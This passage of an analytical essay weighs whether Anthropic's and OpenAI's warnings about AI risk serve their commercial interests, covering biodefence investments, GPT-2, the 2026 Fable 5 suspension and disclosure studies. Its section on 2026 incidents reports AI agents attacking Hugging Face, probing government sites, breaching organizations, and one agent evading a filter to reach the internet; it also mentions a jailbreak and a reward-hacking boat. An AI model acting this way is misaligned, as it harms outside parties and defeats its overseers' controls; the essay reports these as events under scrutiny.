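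### Selling or funding the remedy

A company can profit from a danger by investing in protection against it, and critics can point to OpenAI's record in biology. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help people with only basic relevant training create known biological threats. A month later it applied its High safeguards to its new ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

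OpenAI then invested in companies that defend against biological threats. On 24 October 2025 Valthos, which makes software to detect such threats and speed up the response, announced $30 million from OpenAI's start-up fund and the venture capital firms Lux Capital and Founders Fund. On 13 November Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to develop medical defences against biological threats, announced a $15 million round led by OpenAI. OpenAI contributed only part of each total.

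If governments and hospitals take the warning seriously, they buy more biodefence, and the companies that sell it become more valuable. OpenAI then gains as an investor in those companies, and perhaps also as a supplier if they use its models.

The sums are tiny, though. Even if both companies did extremely well, OpenAI's stakes would be worth little compared with its sales of AI models, and a public warning about bioweapons puts those sales at some risk. A company that sincerely feared biological attacks would probably also fund defences against them. The investments are therefore weak evidence of exaggeration, but they do give OpenAI a financial interest that it ought to mention whenever it discusses biological risk.

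### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

Critics often cite OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fluent English from a short prompt. OpenAI said it would not publish the full model because of concerns about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of hype. Amodei and Clark worked at OpenAI then, and Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

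OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model and said anyone could reproduce it for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The feared disaster did not happen, and GPT-2 now seems primitive by current standards.

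The critics have a fair point here, but OpenAI's original claim was more modest than the headlines. It said it was unsure about the danger and wanted time to study it. OpenAI also earned no direct revenue from holding the model back for nine months, because it then gave the model away.

The next model, GPT-3, fits the critics' account better. In June 2020 OpenAI offered it only through a paid service that ran on OpenAI's own computers, and did not publish the model. The company's stated reasons included preventing misuse and paying for its research. Most leading AI companies now sell access this way, so keeping control of a model often serves both their commercial interest and their stated safety policy.

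### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar overlap of interests in "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. He wanted to explain why regulation so often took forms that economists thought wasteful. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week.

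The two groups didn't need to meet or agree on anything else. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had the money and the motive to support those politicians quietly. Yandle argued that rules with both kinds of support tend to pass and to last.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and company executives who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI start-ups, so he has a financial interest in preventing such barriers.

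Anthropic is an unusual case because it can be both a "Baptist", who supports regulation on moral grounds, and a "bootlegger", who profits from it. Its founders may believe their warnings and also own shares that gain value from the rules they propose. Arguing over which label fits Anthropic is therefore not very useful.

Yandle's idea also doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about the danger or that the law is bad. It is useful in practice because it draws attention to the details of a rule. A government can usually pursue the same moral aim in several ways, and the bootleggers care a great deal which one it picks. For example, a liquor tax would also reduce drinking, but it would not close the bootleggers' competitors on Sundays.

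For AI, this means asking whether a proposed rule contains anything that hurts competitors without reducing the danger. A duty to publish test results would add little work for Anthropic, which already publishes system cards, and more for a competitor that doesn't. But the duty would also give the public information it would otherwise lack. A ban on publishing the weights of models too weak to be plausibly dangerous would be much better evidence that a company supporting it was seeking a commercial advantage.

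### A biologist's complaint

Some critics think Anthropic's alarm harms everyone, including Anthropic. An anonymous biologist argued this in a June 2026 guest post, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. Readers cannot judge the writer's stake, though the blog disclosed that the AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post.

A biologist complained in a post that Anthropic made strong public claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. The biologist feared that governments would believe the claims and impose rules that slowed the search for new treatments. The post warned that such rules might resemble Fable 5's safeguards at launch. If every model had to have those safeguards, the biologist wrote, people could not ask about their own health problems or their undergraduate coursework. Anthropic loosened the safeguards in August, which suggests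 that this criticism was at least partly right.

In the post, the biologist also objected to Amodei's comparison of AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, all of which governments regulate. The biologist argued that all technology is dual use and that anyone who wants special rules for one kind must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist added that people remember the regulations that survived and forget the ones that governments abandoned, such as the US controls that treated cryptography as a munition.

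The demand for evidence is reasonable, but waiting for proof of harm before acting is risky when the harm is an epidemic. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks described a sophisticated company that deliberately frightened people, whereas the biologist described one that didn't understand the field and was likely to damage its own business. Both kinds of company would exaggerate risks, but only the one Sacks described would do so for advantage.

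### The suspension of Fable 5

The biologist was writing just after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. This case is a useful test of the view, because if warnings are a commercial strategy, the strategy failed badly here.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that they said gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June and then to the treasury secretary. On the evening of 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched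 both models off for everyone.

The government's reasons are hard to establish. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown found that Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown said that using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world was unprecedented.

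Officials gave a plainer explanation in public. Sacks, who still advised the White House, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). One official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said there had been no begging and that the company was given a 90-minute deadline without details of the threat. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* included both accounts.

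There were other possible motives for the order. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had damaged trust by adding about 50 organizations to the Mythos list after officials approved it, and that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate contract dispute, which Sacks said had nothing to do with the order. Hoefer (2026) cautioned at the time in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything in the public record was second-hand, much of it from people with something at stake.

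The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

### Whether Anthropic's own warnings played a part

The officials did not cite Anthropic's warnings as a reason for the order in any of their published explanations, but the warnings probably made the jailbreak look more serious. Anthropic had spent two months saying that Mythos was too dangerous to release without safeguards, and Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with safeguards. Anyone who believed the company would worry on hearing that someone had bypassed those safeguards. An official also told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed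 the capability level of Mythos, the model Anthropic had singled out as dangerous.

The anonymous biologist went further and said Anthropic had partly brought the suspension on itself. Amodei had just published an essay that compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for giving the government the power to block dangerous models. But he wanted the government to use that power after an independent assessment, whereas the administration acted within about a day of a phone call.

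Anthropic's warnings may have shaped how officials read the evidence, but officials also had other sources of information. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Politico quoted an unnamed official as saying that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and seen enough evidence of a serious vulnerability.

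Anthropic's defence reveals more about its incentives, because the company emphasized how small the danger was once it threatened sales. It said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Critics could fairly say that Anthropic presented its model as frightening in April and ordinary in June. The two positions are compatible, because the April warning was about the whole model without safeguards and the June defence was about one narrow technique. Still, what Anthropic chose to emphasize suited its interests both times.

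### Whether a suspension can be good marketing

Anthropic seems unlikely to have gained from losing its best product for nearly three weeks. It had filed confidentially for its share offering less than two weeks before, and Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company.

Alberto argued that Anthropic gained anyway. He asked why a company famous for safety didn't simply fix the problem when the government asked, though he granted that patching a jailbreak is not trivial and that refusing was fair. He thought that if Anthropic had quietly complied and released the model again two weeks later, it would have had no "martyrdom to feed from". In his view, the company stayed the underdog by insisting that the problem was minor and fighting in public, where it was smaller than OpenAI and Google and bullied by the government.

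This view has some merit. When a government bans a product as a threat to national security, it endorses the product's power more convincingly than any advertisement could. The suspension also did no obvious lasting damage to Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion beforehand and at about $2 trillion in November. Too much else happened in those months to attribute any of the rise to the suspension.

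Alberto's argument can explain almost anything, which is its weakness. If releasing a model, withholding it and having the government ban it are all marketing, no event could count against the theory. He was also writing on 15 June, before anyone knew how the dispute would end. Anthropic eventually made promises to the government to get its models back, which is roughly what he said a company seeking martyrdom would avoid.

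A better answer for critics is that a commercial strategy can go wrong. A company might exaggerate a danger to impress customers, and a hostile government might then believe it. If so, the suspension was an accident and is little evidence of why Anthropic issued the warnings. It does show that raising alarm is commercially risky, so a company that cared only about profit would have to do it more carefully than Sacks's phrase suggests.

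The terms on which the suspension ended are more helpful to the critics. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively creating a licensing regime that could eventually affect other AI companies. OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request. In the letter that lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting to write the rules for its industry, and it now had a part in writing them. But it gained that role through an order it had fought, which makes it hard to believe that anyone at Anthropic planned it.

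## The view that companies leave out the risks that cost them

Other critics object to what companies rarely mention, rather than to their warnings about catastrophe. They argue that an AI company talks freely about a terrorist who might one day misuse its model, but says much less about harms that could bring it lawsuits, lost sales or blame now. These harms include users coming to depend on a chatbot, workers losing their jobs, training on authors' books without permission, and the company's own accidents.

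Critics accuse companies of selective disclosure. Every warning about bioweapons could be accurate and the public would still get a lopsided picture. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies' occasional disclosures about risk concentrate "almost exclusively" on malicious use and leave out profitable uses that may do just as much harm.

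### Which risks are cheap to discuss

When a company warns about misuse, it is describing wrongdoing by other people. Nobody can sue over an attack that hasn't happened, and the warning may even help sales. Disclosures about copyright can be much more expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company that published a list of the books and websites it trained on would be helping other copyright holders sue it.

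Dependence on chatbots is also becoming a legal problem. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that the bots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Advertising could make companies even less willing to discuss dependence. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported her argument that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she doubted it would honor those promises once it depended on the revenue. A company that sells advertising usually earns more when people stay longer, which gives it a reason not to examine closely why they stay. However, Hitzig was predicting what OpenAI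 would do and did not show that it had hidden anything.

Job loss fits the view less well. Voters and legislators may blame AI companies for it, but business customers buy AI partly to save labour, so a forecast of lost jobs is also a claim that the product works. Amodei, for example, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. If companies do hold back on job loss, they are more likely to withhold detailed findings than general predictions.

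### What companies research

Strauss and colleagues made the best available attempt to measure what companies neglect. They compared research by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research by six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from Anthropic's website. They also collected OpenAI's work from its website.

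They found 9,439 papers on generative AI and searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk". One of OpenAI's small models then checked which of the matching papers concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178. The model also sorted these into eight categories, such as alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), testing, privacy, and harms that appear after a product's release. Because many papers have authors at several institutions, the researchers divided the credit by share of authors, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

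Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, about 16 percent compared with 12 percent. But company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, while work on bias came mostly from universities.

The researchers ran a separate keyword search across all the papers for the harms that concern critics most. After dividing the credit, they counted 67 company papers and 217 university papers on eight topics they considered high-risk, or 4 percent of the companies' output and 6 percent of the universities'. The counts below add up to slightly more, probably because some papers matched more than one topic.

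| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper | Share that concerned safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 | 26% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 | 18% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 85% |
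| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 1.2 | 55% |

Universities wrote roughly 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper, so a much higher ratio on a given topic suggests that companies relatively neglected it. By this measure, companies most neglected misinformation, medicine and finance. None of the papers on behaviour from either group dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots.

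The gap between 4 and 6 percent is small. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 26 more papers on these topics in just over five years, or about one more per company per year. Universities also hardly studied some of these harms, though they had much less to lose from studying them.

Companies' choice of topics doesn't closely follow legal cost. They wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, although a model that invents facts can lead to lawsuits and put off customers. They also did relatively well on copyright, but that means little with only five papers in total. They did worst on misinformation, whose keywords included spam, phishing and disinformation, which are largely the work of malicious outsiders. If companies preferred to write about misuse by outsiders, they should have favoured topics like this one.

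The keywords are also crude. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so a paper about helping doctors write notes would qualify. Only about a quarter of the medical papers and fewer than a fifth of the finance papers were about safety. Universities have medical schools and business schools, which could explain some of the difference even if lawsuits played no part.

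Even a much larger gap would not establish a motive. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, the belief that low-probability catastrophes deserve priority. Researchers who hold that belief would choose to study alignment even if their employer faced no competition or legal risk, so either motive would lead to much the same list of papers.

Published papers also don't fully show what a company knows or says. The sample left out system cards, where companies discuss risks such as persuasion. A company may also study a harm and keep the results to itself. That is a different failing from never studying the harm, but outsiders usually can't tell the two apart.

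Strauss and colleagues have interests of their own. They work for a project that campaigns for disclosure by AI companies. One of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company, and publishers have a stake in arguments about AI and copyright. The study's figures are more useful than its account of the companies' motives, because readers can check the counts and see how modest the difference is.

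### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more directly. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses how much data it used or reports misuse of its model. Wan and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025. It covers 13 companies, which scored 41 out of 100 on average.

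The companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They also said little about the computing power used to build the models, how much people use them, and what effects that use has. The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores with the average.

| Topic | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | 0% | 0% |
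| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| Computing power and energy | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Impact (who uses the model and for what) | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 8% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% |

Companies' silence about their training data is the clearest support for the view in either study. Wan and colleagues say that the copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about this data. Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data, although the press had reported widely on other companies' licensing deals. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models, a subject that could also bring them unwelcome attention.

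Competition can also explain much of this silence. A company may hide how much data and computing power it used because a competitor could learn from that information, even if nobody were suing. A reader who sees only a blank answer can't tell whether the company feared lawsuits or competitors.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies on average disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and suggest that reporting risks could increase a company's liability. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies most often accused of alarmism, were exceptions. Both scored 60 percent on risks and 25 percent on capabilities, and they were among only four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. The risk and capability scores aren't strictly comparable, because one of the four questions about capabilities was whether the company had disclosed the overlap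 between its training data and its tests, and no company had.

A company can also score well on risks in the index while leaving out the ones that cost it money. It earns a point for publishing the list of risks it considered, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such lists may be narrower than those outsiders would draw up. The index therefore can't show whether a company talks about bioweapons instead of user dependence.

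Companies have sometimes published more about costly risks than this view would predict. Anthropic released findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of which work tasks people use Claude for, which bears directly on jobs. Wan and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing much more than Anthropic about mental health, in an addition to its GPT-5 system card. By then the lawsuits against Character.AI had made the subject hard to avoid, so OpenAI may have been responding to pressure. Still, a company that wanted only to avoid liability would probably have published less.

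IBM scored 95, which makes it hard for other companies to argue that disclosure is impossible. But IBM had a commercial reason to disclose. It sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and its marketing contrasts its models with ones trained on pirated data. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to businesses, but they have large consumer products and far more at stake in the race to build the best model.

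The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell by 17 points from the previous year. This is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had replaced or changed most of the questions and made several of them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, which is better evidence. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled its answers themselves. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so Anthropic's low marks may partly reflect a decision not to submit one.

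### OpenAI's economists

Employees can sometimes reveal what a company decided not to publish, which can't be learned from counts of papers. In late 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, Wired relied on four anonymous sources, who said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team.

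One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. He described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company in a farewell message to colleagues, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI disputed this account. It said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

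Kwon's memo is compatible with the complaint. If economists have to wait until the company has a remedy before they publish a problem, the public will hear about the problem late. A team with a wider remit could also be more cautious about particular findings, publishing more papers in total but fewer unwelcome ones. But Kwon's principle is also reasonable for a company to hold, and he may have meant only that OpenAI should both publish problems and work on remedies.

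This is the most direct evidence for the view, because people inside the company described a change in what it would publish and linked it to the company's interests. The evidence is still limited, because all the later articles depend on Wired's reporting, and three of the four sources may have shared a grievance or relied on the same colleague's account. Without the title of a shelved paper or a summary of its findings, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI suppressed an important result or rejected a weak one. Research teams at universities also argue about publication.

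The economists had already been through one reorganization. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left and said the company was disbanding it. Fortune (2024) reported that his staff were joining other teams and that the team's economic researchers were also moving. Researchers who study a product's effects generally have more freedom when they don't report to the people who sell it, so where the economists went matters as much as how many there are.

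### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson was unusually well placed to see what OpenAI left out of its statements about risk. His title was Safety Transparency Lead, and in three and a half years at the company he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He also helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

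The safety employee who resigned from OpenAI argued that the company depends on trial and error, releasing a system, looking for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he thought the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care.

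People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough on their own. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but found this almost impossible because the company was moving so fast.

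OpenAI rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. OpenAI had done so about a week earlier, when it stopped training its most capable models. The company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

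Robinson's resignation does not prove that the safety reports were misleading. In the passages that the press quoted, he does not say that OpenAI made him remove a finding or that any of the 12 reports was false. He accuses the company of carelessness, not secrecy. If he had seen censorship, he would have had good reason to mention it when he attacked his former employer in a national magazine. But doing so would have meant criticizing his own work, and former employees often remain bound by confidentiality.

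His account does suggest that information can be left out without anyone ordering it. A launch report can describe every test accurately but omit how rushed the testers were. Fortune's sources said that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. A reader who knew that might trust the test results less, so the time allowed is arguably material. But it is a fact about the company, and a system card mostly describes the model.

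Gulf News also reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, in August 2026. The company said other teams would continue the work. It had dissolved Brundage's team in much the same way two years earlier. Spreading the work across teams makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for the next report and whether that person could delay a launch, though neither change shows that OpenAI now publishes less about risk.

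### Accidents in other people's systems

A company's own accidents are probably the best test of this view, because they embarrass the company, they may expose it to claims from the people affected, and it often learns of them before anyone else. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems they had no permission to use. The time each company took to disclose this can at least be measured.

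OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured security tests, the earliest of them in April.

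OpenAI reported more incidents in September. The Associated Press wrote that the company's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September, the Press Trust of India described a separate case in which an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | Who disclosed it first, and when | Lag |
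|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days from the end of the attack to Hugging Face's announcement; 37 days from OpenAI's discovery to its technical report |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Between three and four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Probably weeks or months |
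| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Five days at most |

OpenAI can be excused for not being the first to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because it didn't yet know that its agents had carried it out. The 37-day delay before its technical report is also excusable, because OpenAI was waiting for two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to be ready with their own reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A quicker account would have been less complete and harder to trust. It is more worrying that OpenAI went a week without noticing what its agents had done, but that shows poor monitoring rather than a lack of candour.

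Anthropic's lag is the longest and the hardest to interpret. The company may have found the April breach only in July, when the attack on Hugging Face gave every AI developer a reason to recheck its old tests, and in that case the lag would be innocent. Or it may have known for weeks and said nothing while it prepared its share offering. The date of the breach alone is not enough to tell which happened, and it would help much more to know when someone at Anthropic first understood what had occurred.

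Companies can also have an honourable reason to delay disclosure. Security researchers who find a weakness in someone else's system normally tell the owner privately and wait for a repair before they publish, because an early announcement could help other attackers. This could explain some of the delay over the government sites. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, in The News International, reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. This justification for delay is weaker when the owner has already fixed the problem or when there was nothing to fix.

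The five-day lag is short, and OpenAI disclosed that incident even though the outside chatbot's owner might never have noticed it. Anthropic also volunteered the lapse in its contractors' biological filters. These disclosures suggest that neither company reliably hides its embarrassing accidents.

A list like this can't settle the matter, because it contains only incidents that became public. If a company detected a small breach, fixed it and told no one, the incident would not appear in the table. Long lags are evidence of slowness, but short ones are weak evidence of how many accidents a company never disclosed. Hugging Face could on its own detect an attack by hundreds of agents, but a small business with no security staff might not notice a single intrusion and would have to rely on the AI company to report it.

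### Whether catastrophe distracts people from present harms

Some critics go further and argue that talk of catastrophe does damage by itself, because it draws attention away from harms already happening. If they are right, a company could benefit from warning of catastrophe even if the warnings led to no regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked how worried people were about various risks.

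The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which generally concerned them more. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

The sample was large, and the result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and a frightening headline uses it up. But the questions did not force participants to choose between risks, so they could say they were very worried about all of them. Legislators have limited time, so a committee that spends its hearings on bioweapons has fewer days left for teenagers' use of chatbots, however worried its members are about either.

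Researchers inside companies also have limited time, and those testing models on virology can't spend the same hours studying dependence. A survey of the public doesn't measure how a company divides its budget. The counts by Strauss and colleagues are more relevant, but they can't show that companies would have studied present harms more if they had worried less about catastrophe. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of speeches and essays by company leaders.

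More importantly, companies can do harm by leaving out a risk even if nobody is distracted from it. People may be as worried as ever about chatbots and teenagers and still not know what a company found when it studied the subject. The experiments tested whether warnings about some risks reduce concern about other risks. But the critics' better point is that companies hold information the public needs and have a reason not to release it.

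Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is extinction. If that is right, a company that wanted to keep the public calm would do better to talk about extinction than about its products' effects on teenagers, which is what these critics suspect companies of doing. But talking about extinction would also be one of the less effective ways to frighten the public into demanding regulation, which is what Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to do.

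## The view that the warnings are sincere and often right

Defenders think the people giving the warnings simply believe them, whereas both groups of critics explain the warnings by how they benefit the companies. Defenders say the founders feared advanced AI before they had anything to sell, and that a developer is usually the first to see what a new model can do. They also think a company that saw a danger and kept quiet would behave much worse than one that profited from mentioning it.

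In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes the fullest case for this view and calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He isn't neutral, since he has co-written forecasts of AI catastrophe with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people he cites.

### Fears that came before the products

Alexander's best evidence is a 62-page record of a debate dated 27 October 2013. In the debate, Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about it. At the time, OpenAI did not exist and Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

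In December 2016, Amodei and Clark, then both at OpenAI, published a blog post about a program they had trained to get a high score in a boat racing game. The boat circled through the same targets endlessly, crashing into walls and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the speech that Sacks attacked, Clark (2025) recalled that Amodei loved the boat because it explained the safety problem, and that the two of them felt "a little frightened" in OpenAI's early years. The blog post is better evidence of their sincerity than Clark's recollection, which he shared only after he had a company to defend.

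In 2017 Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing AI developers could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI avert an arms race by building a coalition of AI developers. The New Yorker reported, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei called for much the same coalition in his September 2026 essay, so he can hardly have come up with the idea to help the share offering.

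These documents are mostly about AI systems that escape control, and warnings about bioterrorism came later. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei telling a Senate committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale" in several fields, "and especially biology". Anthropic was already selling Claude by then but did not launch its biology business until two years later.

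The dates make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product, but they can't show whether he now voices them more loudly because doing so helps the company.

### How Amodei and Clark answer the critics

After Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, Amodei published a statement defending the company's support for SB 53, the California safety law. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". This is a good answer for start-ups that are Anthropic's customers, but it doesn't cover those that build on free models.

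The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the idea that AI could wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous". It also reported that Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he discussed possible remedies in every interview, but that people saw three-second clips on social media and concluded he was marketing. His answer explains why he might sound gloomier than he is, but it doesn't address whether sounding gloomy helps Anthropic.

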